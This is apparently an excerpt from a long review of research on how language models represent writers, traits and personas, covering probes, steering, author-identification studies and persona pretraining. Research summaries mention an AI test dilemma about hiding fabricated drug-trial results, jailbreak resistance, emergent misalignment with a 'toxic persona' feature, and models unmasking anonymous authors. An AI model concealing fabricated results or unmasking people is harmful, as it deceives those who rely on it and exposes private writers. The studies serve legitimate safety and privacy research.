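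| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop to 11.9% is weak evidence by itself because almost any interference might make a network play worse, though over 98% of this network's moves were still legal. The improvement after random moves is much harder to explain as damage. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

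The network could evidently play better than it did, and it played badly because bad moves were the likely continuation. The theory of simulators predicts this for any writer who makes mistakes. It is unclear whether the network estimated the two players' strengths separately. Chess websites usually pair people of similar strength, so a single estimate for the whole game would predict the moves almost as well.

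### Keeping track of a hidden state

A player's rating is constant throughout a game, but other hidden variables change within a text, such as who is speaking in a thread or whether Ruth has found out about Aldo's telephone call. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied whether transformers track a changing hidden variable as Bayes' rule prescribes.

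One example is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. The hidden state is the current position in the cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to give 0 and 1 equal probabilities for the next digit. After reading "01", they know the next digit is the random one, so they give equal probabilities again, but now they also know the digit after it will be a 0.

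A belief state is the set of probabilities that a reader should assign to the possible hidden states, given the text so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the belief state after a new token x is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The matrix T(x) contains, for every pair of hidden states, the probability that a process in the first state produces x and moves to the second. Multiplying η T(x) by the column of ones, **1**, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, adapted to a hidden state that can change.

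When a process has three hidden states, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one of the hidden states. Shai and colleagues chose a process whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales. They trained a transformer on sequences from this process, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

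The team ran controls to test whether a linear map with 64 dimensions to choose from could produce any picture. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked nearly as well on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the belief states so that each text had the wrong one, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became clearer during training as the loss fell.

Another process had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept track of differences that would only affect later predictions, as a predictor must when Dan and Okafor are equally likely to begin a comment with "I". This information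 was spread across several layers, and the last layer, which the network uses to predict the next token, did not contain all of it.

The same geometry also appears in recurrent networks, according to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), so it doesn't depend on the transformer's design. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) covers hidden states with several parts, a closer match to a person who is both a landlord and a lay preacher. As its title indicates, transformers can represent these parts separately, without needing an entry for every combination.

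*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) considers mixtures in which each sequence comes from a single source, like a document with one author. It cites a finding by Ray and colleagues (2026) that the geometry of belief states becomes sparser as the context grows, as expected if the text gradually rules out sources. It also describes how a network, as it learns from more data, switches from a general method of inferring the source from the context to a predictor specialised for the sources it trained on. A similar change in language models would make them better at continuing text by authors who are common in the training data, but might not help with strangers such as Dan.

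### What a source label is worth

Another way to test the argument is to give the network each text's source and see how much this helps. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. A model with ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

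However, the labels didn't make the model better at predicting held-out text. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for a model trained normally on the same amount of data. The benefit on the tests also didn't depend much on what the addresses mean. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. When they used short descriptions of each document's topic, written by another model, it was 56.6. The labels seem to have helped by grouping similar documents, and grouping by topic worked about as well as grouping by source.

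The addresses affected what the model wrote. On a test of common-sense knowledge, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made its writing less toxic. The same address also reduced toxicity in the model with ordinary training, though by less, so that model had evidently learned something about how writing differs between sites without systematic labelling.

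In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a drawback of such labels. They generated sequences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half the training sequences had labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, depending on the network. The other half had blanks in place of labels. Labels given at test time reduced the loss substantially, as the mixture argument predicts. When no labels were given at test time, the networks trained with labels had about the same loss as the network trained without them.

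Although their average losses were similar, the networks differed greatly on short texts. Higuchi and colleagues gave each network the beginning of a sequence, without labels, and counted how often the completed sequence was grammatical.

| Choices revealed in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens | After 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
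| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After five tokens, probes found almost no information about which grammar was being read in the networks trained with three or five labels, but they did find it in the network trained without labels. A network that can rely on labels doesn't seem to learn to make full use of a small amount of evidence. If so, the scarcity of bylines on the web may be one reason language models learn to infer anything about writers, and a model's success with a famous name in the prompt is weak evidence of how well it would recognise the same person from a few unsigned sentences.

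### What an individual author is worth

A website can have thousands of contributors, so its address is a poor substitute for a writer's identity. Few studies have directly measured how much identifying the individual writer improves predictions, and most of them are old. In *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012), a statistical model of word choice in research papers predicted a paper better when given its author, but mainly when it was given few of the paper's own words. This is expected, since a longer text provides more evidence of its own. *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019) found that recurrent networks also predicted text better with information about authors, although one way of supplying it usually made their predictions worse.

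Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, gave a language model a separate numerical representation of words for each user, alongside a general one. This reduced perplexity by 4.7%, or about 0.07 bits per word. The saving is small, but many times the 0.005 bits in the earlier illustration, where one token in a hundred depended on a commenter's side. It probably reflects the subjects people like to discuss as well as their style and opinions. Current models use context much better, so the writer's identity may improve their predictions less.

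*Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024) reports a larger gain. Further training on a single author reduced the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on that author's other text by up to 13.6%, or about 0.21 bits per token. The largest reduction was for an eighteenth-century writer, and much of it may come from learning the English of the period.

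In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small network from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, using the same amount of text for each. They kept one book by each novelist out of training and repeated the process with ten random selections. In every case, the network predicted its own novelist's missing book better than it predicted the other novelists' books.

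Novelists also differ in their subjects and the names of their characters, so the team removed parts of the text and trained the networks again. With common function words such as "the" and "of" masked, the networks still reliably distinguished their own author for six of the eight authors. They did so for five when everything except function words was masked, and for only three when trained on sequences of parts of speech, such as noun and verb.

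L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson provide a stricter comparison because both wrote books about the land of Oz. Networks trained on their Oz books could distinguish the two authors. They also correctly attributed a book by each author set outside Oz, so they had learned more than the contents of Oz. These results show that an author's habits help a model predict their writing. But each network was trained on only one author, so the results don't show that a single network trained on all eight would distinguish them.

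### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

In August 2026, Minder and colleagues reported what happens when a single consistent persona appears throughout a realistic training corpus. Their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, inserts short first-person comments into ordinary documents. Another language model writes the comments according to a constitution, a document that sets out the values the persona should have. Each comment responds to the text before it and may cite an article of the constitution. A special marker before each comment shows that the speaker has changed.

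The team annotated 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. These were all the documents that a classifier had rated harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text. The team trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

At each size, one model saw the comments throughout training and another saw the same comments only in the final phase. Both learned from the same tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing. All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations whose answers expressed the planted persona's values. One test afterwards used moral dilemmas facing an AI system, none of which the training had covered. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated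 and must decide whether to report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug.

At the smaller size, the model with early comments chose the risky option about 4 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. At the larger size, the difference was 19 points. The early-comment model's advantage over a model with no comments also grew, from about 2 points to 18. But late comments did at least as well as early ones at making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The larger models also had five times as much training text, so the growth could be due to size, data or both, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

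The benefit on the dilemmas depended on connecting the assistant to the persona from pretraining, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. The answers in post-training had to resemble that persona's comments. When the team used the original answers from public datasets instead, most of the benefit disappeared. Using the same marker in both stages made little difference. The model had apparently learned the persona as one voice among many, and post-training had to teach the assistant to use it.

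A further test separated what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned in post-training. The team removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that would normally lead it to cite that article. Averaged over five articles, the model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while a model that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all. The assistant must have learned those citations in pretraining, as expected under the persona selection model.

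The form of the comments also mattered. At the smaller model size, third-person comments and plain summaries did little to improve adherence to the constitution. This suggests that the model learned from text in which someone expressed values, and not just from descriptions of them, although a small model might be poor at transferring information from one form to the other.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training selects a persona but can't install values that pretraining did not teach. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tried only fairly light post-training and did not use reinforcement learning. The connection was also fragile, as further training on chemistry material weakened the values in all the models, although the ones with early comments still showed them more strongly than the others. As evidence about simulating writers, the study has the same limitation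 as the work on arithmetic agents, which is that a marker always indicated when the persona was speaking.

### From invented writers to natural text

These experiments can establish cause and effect. When Joshi and colleagues changed only how consistent three agents were, the network's predictions about another agent reversed. Minder and colleagues changed only when a persona appeared in training, and the finished assistant made different choices. Andreas and Karvonen intervened on the network's activations and changed what it produced. Observing a finished commercial model can't support such conclusions, because its training text contains millions of writers and many other regularities.

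But writers may be much harder to tell apart in natural text. The toy encyclopedia had only three kinds of author, all equally common, and the high scores depend on how much their beliefs differed. If A and B authors shared 90% of their beliefs, a ten-statement article by an A author would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing nothing that a B author would reject. Even an ideal reader couldn't tell whether an A or a B author wrote such an article, and learning the difference would improve a network's predictions much less.

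Length can make up for this. With a hundred statements, the chance of finding nothing distinctive falls below one in 30,000. A predictor has many opportunities to detect a habit or an opinion in a newspaper columnist's thousand words, but may have none in the two or three lines that someone like dockside_dan leaves under a link.

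## Whether models can tell who wrote a text

If a model learns about writers in order to predict their text, it may be able to use that knowledge to identify who wrote a text. Testers have asked models directly. They have also tested this without asking, by giving the model a document that ends where the author's name would come next.

### A name as the next token

In an early test that relied only on layout, Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, gave the base model of GPT-4 a comment from an online forum, followed by the words "comment by", and recorded the probabilities for the next token. The model assigned about 92% to the right username for a commenter who had posted more than 11,000 comments on the site. For a comment by another person in the same discussion, it assigned only about 6% to the right name and ranked three other names higher.

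Naming a text's author is very close to the training task. Many web pages print a name below a comment, an article or a letter, and a network in training incurs log loss on that name as it does on any other text. Counting only the most likely spelling, GPT-4's base model had a loss of 0.24 bits on the prolific commenter's username, while davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff, had a loss of 6.3 bits. On the other commenter's name, their losses were 4.1 and 13.3 bits. Both are base models, so they must have learned whatever they knew about these people from prediction.

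Some of this success has little to do with recognising anyone. A prolific commenter's name is a reasonable guess on any page from that site, and GPT-4's base model gave it a probability of 2.4% even after the other person's comment. The subject also reduced the number of likely candidates, because few people discuss language models in public in such detail. But the model responded to the writer even in the less successful case. The second commenter's name was about 1,100 times as likely after their own comment as after the prolific commenter's, though the ratio is this large partly because one name took nearly all the probability after the prolific commenter's comment. Even davinci-002 shifted its tiny probabilities in the right direction, by a factor of about four for each name.

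### Piper's unpublished drafts

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described a harder set of tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave 125 words of an unpublished column about a foreign political comedy to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and it named her as the most likely author. She had turned off the memory feature, and Claude gave the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other well-known essayists.

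The opening of a political column considerably narrows the list of likely authors, so Piper then tried other genres, including some in which she had never published. Claude identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel.

Claude failed to identify people with little public writing, but some of its wrong guesses were their friends. It named two other members of the same chat channel, one of whom was Piper, from messages by one of Piper's close friends, and it named other mutual friends from other passages. Piper thinks friends pick up habits of style from their subculture. If so, the model could place an unknown writer in a social circle and then name a better-known member. Identifying the circle might be nearly as useful as identifying the writer for predicting what the friend would write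 next.

The models' explanations were much less impressive than their answers. Claude justified one answer by saying that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation, famously love the film Piper reviewed. Piper doubts this. ChatGPT wrote that the application essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas. Piper concluded that the models invented these reasons after answering. One reader agreed, arguing that a model asked to explain itself constructs a plausible link between the text and its answer.

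The same reader also wondered whether Piper's habit of testing models this way had itself entered the training data. Claude might then guess her whenever someone gives it this test with a text that sounds roughly like hers, which would also explain why it named her for her friend's messages. This could have made her name a more likely guess from the start, but it doesn't explain why Claude named other friends for other passages. Another reader repeated the test and at first got Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that most of the guesses were on a list of writers in the reader's own account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Tom Chivers replicated the finding with part of his own 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), but that is a weaker test because the published book may have been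 in the training data.

### One text and no list of candidates

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can identify a text's author, which a few writers testing their own drafts can't establish. Their preprint, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, dated 1 December, used 18,677 texts that were either private or very recent, so the models were unlikely to have memorised who wrote them. The models received one text at a time and had to name its author, list their evidence and state their confidence. They had no web search, list of candidates or other writing samples.

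The largest set consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Only one team member, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, had access to them. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, or 50.2% when the name had to match exactly. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, scored 48.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the comparison with downloadable weights, scored 5.4%.

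The team also tested 1,258 recent Reddit comments of at least 200 words each. Fable 5.2 gave the commenter's exact username for 31% of them, but the rate depended heavily on how much the commenter had posted in the same subreddit (one of Reddit's many forums) during an earlier 12-month period.

| Earlier posts and comments | Comments tested | Right username |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 | 2.1% |
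| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% |

The pattern was the same for fiction. Fable 5.2 named the writer of all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book-review site Goodreads, but it named the writer of only 4% of stories by authors with no profile there.

Desai and colleagues also gave the models each person's name alone and asked them to rate how familiar they were with that person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its successes better than the accounts' activity did. So the models mostly recognise people whose writing they have already seen a lot of. If dockside_dan is new to the internet, they would almost certainly fail to identify him from his three dozen words about insurance.

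More reasoning helped mainly with authors who were slightly familiar to the models. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts. For very familiar accounts, it barely changed, from 88% to 89%. Reasoning lets a model write at length about possible authors before it answers. A network can't do this while predicting the next word of a comment, so the low-effort results are a better guide to how well it could recognize an author during ordinary prediction.

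Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether it was right. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80%. The confidence of DeepSeek's model was a much worse guide, averaging 43% when only 5% of its answers were correct.

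### Style, subject and citations

A model could name a specialist from knowing who works on a topic, without recognising how they write. Desai and colleagues checked this with public reviews from scientific journals. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer 28% of the time when it read the review, compared with 2% when it saw only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. Topic was a much better clue to who wrote 34 new papers on language technology. Given the title and abstract, Opus 5.5 named two researchers in the field, and at least one was an author for 53% of the papers. With the full text, the figure was 76%.

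Some of the evidence in a full text is also trivial. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own work, but only 17% of those who didn't. Such a citation can reveal who the reviewer is without helping to predict how they would argue.

To test how much depended on wording, the team had another model rewrite the texts to disguise their style but keep their meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on 398 private reviews by six researchers, but only from 20% to 16% on stories. Wording evidently matters a great deal in some genres, while in others the subject and the choice of details still identify the author. Models that rely on these cues can still be good simulators, because a persona includes what someone cares about as well as how they write.

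When a language model had written the text, Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers' models. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It also attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. Desai and colleagues point to reports that Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output, so the style may have been Claude's. As with Piper's friends, Fable 5.2 named a similar but more familiar writer.

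### Writers with no name to recall

Most people who write online are not famous enough for a model to name, but a model may still be able to tell that two texts came from the same unknown person. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested this in *AuthBench* with 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. They turned each text into a list of numbers by averaging a model's activations over it, then searched for the most similar texts. With a pool of 21,808 to search, the best model found another text by the same author among its top five results only 25.8% of the time. A simple method based on counting short strings of characters did so 19.7% of the time.

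The models score far better on a different measure. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of texts, the best model gave a same-author pair a higher similarity score than a different-author pair 96.8% of the time. But many of the different-author pairs must also have differed in language or genre, which makes them easy to tell apart. And in a pool of 21,808 texts, an error rate of 3.2% means that roughly 700 wrong texts score higher than the right one.

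Post-training made almost no difference to the scores. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 25.3% on the search and 96.7% on the pairs, while its post-trained version scored 24.7% and 96.8%. These models therefore learned nearly all of what they represent about unknown authors from predicting text, before anyone trained them to answer questions.

Models can also infer facts about a writer they can't name. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. *SPARC* (2026), which extends this kind of inference to transcribed speech, puts the number of profiles at 520. People often mention their city or job in passing, so some of these inferences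 need only ordinary reading comprehension. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports another test, with 300 artificial authors. A probe estimated an author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the same age for every author. A language model had written these authors' comments to fit assigned profiles, which may have made age easier to detect than in real life.

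Lee (2026) tested such inferences in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, giving six models three short, real exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the youngest had written the most formal answer. Asked to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes, Claude Fable 5 placed the teenager correctly in 33 of 36 attempts, and DeepSeek V4 in only 4 of 42. Three of the models did no better than chance overall, although their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. When the models had to estimate the teenager's age without any options, even the best was right only a third of the time, counting any estimate within three years or any range that included 17.

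Lee chose the texts because they defy stereotypes, so these numbers don't measure how often models misjudge age. Formal prose probably comes from adults more often than from teenagers, and an ideal guesser with only that information would also get this case wrong, though with less confidence. The mistake may not harm prediction much, because a model simulating a careful adult could still predict the next sentence of a careful teenager's exam answer quite well.

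### Counting the people in a conversation

In a thread or a scene, a model must also work out which lines belong to the same person. Usernames usually settle this, but in *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) tested a model without them. They gave GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, 120 dialogues from six collections, removing the speakers' names but keeping the breaks between turns, and asked it how many people were speaking. It gave the exact number for about 34% of the dialogues and was within one for 72%.

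Always guessing a typical number, such as four, might also come within one quite often, so the 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how often. Xu and colleagues point out that counting people is not the same as attributing lines to them. A model could get the number right by counting the people addressed by name, without being able to tell who said what.

Their other results suggest that attribution is difficult. When asked whether the same person was speaking in real dialogues, a model with 9 billion weights was right 53% of the time from the transcript alone and 65% of the time with correct speaker labels. The model is small and struggled even with the labels, but its near-chance accuracy without them suggests that a model following a real thread relies heavily on the usernames.

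### From recognising a writer to predicting one

In probability theory, recognising a writer and predicting one are closely related. For any consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

p(text | name) / p(text) = p(name | text) / p(name)

The right-hand side is the factor by which reading the text raises the probability of the name, and the left-hand side is the factor by which knowing the name raises the probability of the text. Suppose a model gives a username a probability of 1 in 4,000 before reading a 200-word comment and 50% afterward. The factor is 2,000, so knowing the name would have saved 11 bits over the comment, or about 0.055 bits per word. Recognizing an author in a way that alarms people on the internet can therefore correspond to a very small improvement in prediction. Welch and colleagues measured a similar saving, 0.07 bits per word, when they gave a model information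 about each user.

A real network's probabilities needn't be consistent in this way. It could learn to predict the name at the bottom of a page from the text above it, but not use that knowledge when predicting the text. To name a writer, the network must also link the person's habits to a particular string of letters, which it doesn't need to do to continue a stranger's comment. A network could therefore fail to name dockside_dan and still have an excellent model of how he argues.

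Desai and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 in the other direction, from name to text. They gave it the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, with the subreddit for each, and had it write two comments in each person's style. Then they asked it who had written the comments. It recognised the imitated person in at least one comment for 45% of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, 4% of the 219 that it rated as familiar but had failed to identify, and none of the 149 that were neither familiar nor identified.

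The two abilities thus tend to occur together, as they should if they draw on the same knowledge. But the model failed to produce a recognisable imitation of more than half the people it could identify. The same model also judged the imitations, and it may have responded to a writer's favourite subject more than to a convincing voice. The request gave the model a name and asked for an imitation, whereas a model continuing an unsigned comment has to pick up on the writer without being asked to. None of these tests measured whether a model that can name the author of half a comment is any better at predicting the other half.

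## Traces of writers and characters inside the network

To find out whether a network uses what it has inferred about a writer, researchers have to examine its activations and test the effects of changing them, as Andreas did with his toy encyclopedia and Karvonen with chess. In large language models, researchers have found representations of traits, character types and the speaker's emotions. They have not found a representation of one whole person, though their methods would probably miss it if it existed.

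### Reading activations and changing them

At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of several thousand numbers. We can treat this list, written h, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many properties of text correspond roughly to directions in this space. The further h lies in a property's direction, the more strongly the text has that property.

A linear probe finds such a direction from labelled examples. To look for a landlord direction, researchers would collect activations on texts by landlords and by tenants, then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for landlords and low for tenants. They would then test the probe on new texts. A simpler method, the difference of means, averages the activations over each group and subtracts:

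v = h̄(landlords) − h̄(tenants)

With both methods, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are zero for any given token. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts where it is most active.

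A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes this point about speech models, whose activations contain enough information for a probe to identify the speaker. A probe might distinguish Dan from Okafor by their apostrophes alone, even if the network had not inferred who owns property. Karvonen's probe for chess skill partly worked even on an untrained network.

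Researchers test whether the network uses the information by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text. Steering can mislead too, because a large enough multiple will garble the text or produce the trait in a way that never happens in normal use. Careful researchers therefore try both adding and subtracting v, check that the text remains coherent, and compare the results with those from random directions. They can also copy an activation from one text into the same place in another, so that the network receives only values it produces naturally.

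### From product reviews to truthful answers

Researchers were already using both reading and steering in 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Reviewers disagree about products, so a reviewer's opinion is a hidden variable, much like a commenter's verdict on the rent cap.

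The network had 4,096 units, each of which holds one number. The team classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.88% accuracy using all the units, and 92.30% using just one. The training data had no sentiment labels, so the network had learned to represent sentiment only because it helps predict the next character. When the team held that unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Some of the unfavourable ones still contained praise, including one that began "Great little item" and went on to complain about attaching it to a crib.

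The value of this "sentiment neuron" rose and fell within a review as the writer moved between praise and complaint, so it didn't quite represent the reviewer's overall opinion. Radford and colleagues also suspected that the network concentrated on the last few sentences of a long document. A model of the reviewer would have to retain the information that the reviewer wants a refund, even after a sentence praising the product's colour.

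Six years later, Joshi and colleagues looked for a more lasting disposition in natural text. They gave Alpaca, a small post-trained model, questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. Probes on the activations at the end of each question predicted whether the answer would be true before the model began writing it. The best probe had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65%. It did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories of question, so it wasn't relying only on the topic.

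Joshi and colleagues think the model infers from a question whether a truthful sort of person is likely to answer it. But many of the questions contain a false assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may be detecting that instead.

They also trained Alpaca on true answers and tested it on unrelated questions from the same collection. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary question-and-answer data didn't raise it. A general truthfulness trait would explain these results, but a habit of answering "no", which is often correct in that collection, would also explain them in part. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that the model learned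 a general trait is therefore stronger for untruthfulness than for truthfulness.

### Trait directions early in pretraining

Alpaca had already gone through post-training, so probing it can't show what a model learns from prediction alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied a base model, OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion weights and whose developers have published copies saved throughout its training. At 17 points in that training, the researchers looked for directions corresponding to their four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

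Researchers usually find a trait direction by instructing an assistant to show the trait. That doesn't suit a base model, so the team described a character called Alex in the third person. One description had Alex acting "with intent to cause harm", and another described him as harmless. The model then continued a text about a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet. The team used 20 situations and five wordings of each description.

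Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The team kept only the continuations that passed on both, averaged their activations at one layer, and subtracted the average for the opposite description. They then steered the model on 20 new prompts, using

h ← h + c μ v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer in the model being steered. c therefore sets the size of the push as a fraction of μ, so pushes are comparable between an early copy of the model and a late one.

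The team could extract working directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier copies of the model wrote incoherently or didn't express the traits, so the method couldn't have found a direction in them even if one existed. The evil direction had reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, a small share of pretraining but roughly the length of 100,000 novels.

The traits appeared at different times, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the order depends on how common and how simple each trait is in web text, and that a joke requires more skill with language than a threat.

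The directions also changed a good deal, as measured by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in such a large space would have a cosine very close to 0. The earliest usable directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final versions, and most of the change happened early in training. The model's portrayal of evil changed too, as Alex's cruelty for its own sake became more common in the continuations.

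Even the early directions could steer the post-trained model, although later ones did so more strongly. Post-training reduced the impolite, evil and sycophantic traits without removing the directions that control them. The first stage, which trained the model on example responses, weakened only the effect of the impolite direction. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened in the next stage, when developers trained the model to prefer some responses over others.

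The team also extracted the evil direction from dialogue and from narration, and tested whether each version worked on the other kinds of text. The table shows how many points steering added to the evil score on the 100-point scale. Without steering, the scores were between 1 and 2.

| Text used to find the direction | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
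| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Only the 3.7 could plausibly be due to chance. The model apparently uses one representation of evil for a person in a description, a speaker in a dialogue and a character in a story, as we would expect of a trait that many personas share. The averages are modest, but the scores varied so much between continuations that steering must have changed some greatly and others hardly at all.

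The main results held for a second model, Apertus-8B, with some differences. Its earliest published copy comes from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, which is too late to check whether directions form as early as 0.22%. Humour was easier to steer than in OLMo. Evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version, so an early direction doesn't always remain effective after later training.

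This is the clearest evidence that predicting text is enough to produce representations of human traits that affect what a model writes. However, the prompt stated that Alex meant harm, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could infer this from Alex's conduct, as it would have to infer Dan's irritation from his comment. The early evil direction may also have represented little more than words associated with harm, and a judge that sees only the text can't easily tell a malicious character from a passage full of malicious words.

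### Types of character

A character is a combination of traits, and some features seem to represent familiar combinations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why models trained on insecure code or bad advice become malicious in general. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on text from its pretraining data. Then they compared the model's activations before and after further training on bad advice, and steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

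The "toxic persona" feature has the strongest effect on malicious behaviour. In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and decreasing it made the corrupted models less malicious. Several other features in the top ten represent sarcasm, including one that is most active on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters.

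Wang and colleagues call this a persona feature because it is consistently linked to one type of character. Steering with it produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, which fits a villain who has his facts right. Steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors, which makes sense because sarcastic speakers often say things that are false. But the team was searching for features that make a model malicious, so we can't tell from these results how many of the other two million features represent characters.

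In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of characters. They had three post-trained models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers to get one point per role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these points. The dimension that accounted for the most variation was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, tricksters and ghosts were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The model's default Assistant character was close to the extreme on the consultants' side.

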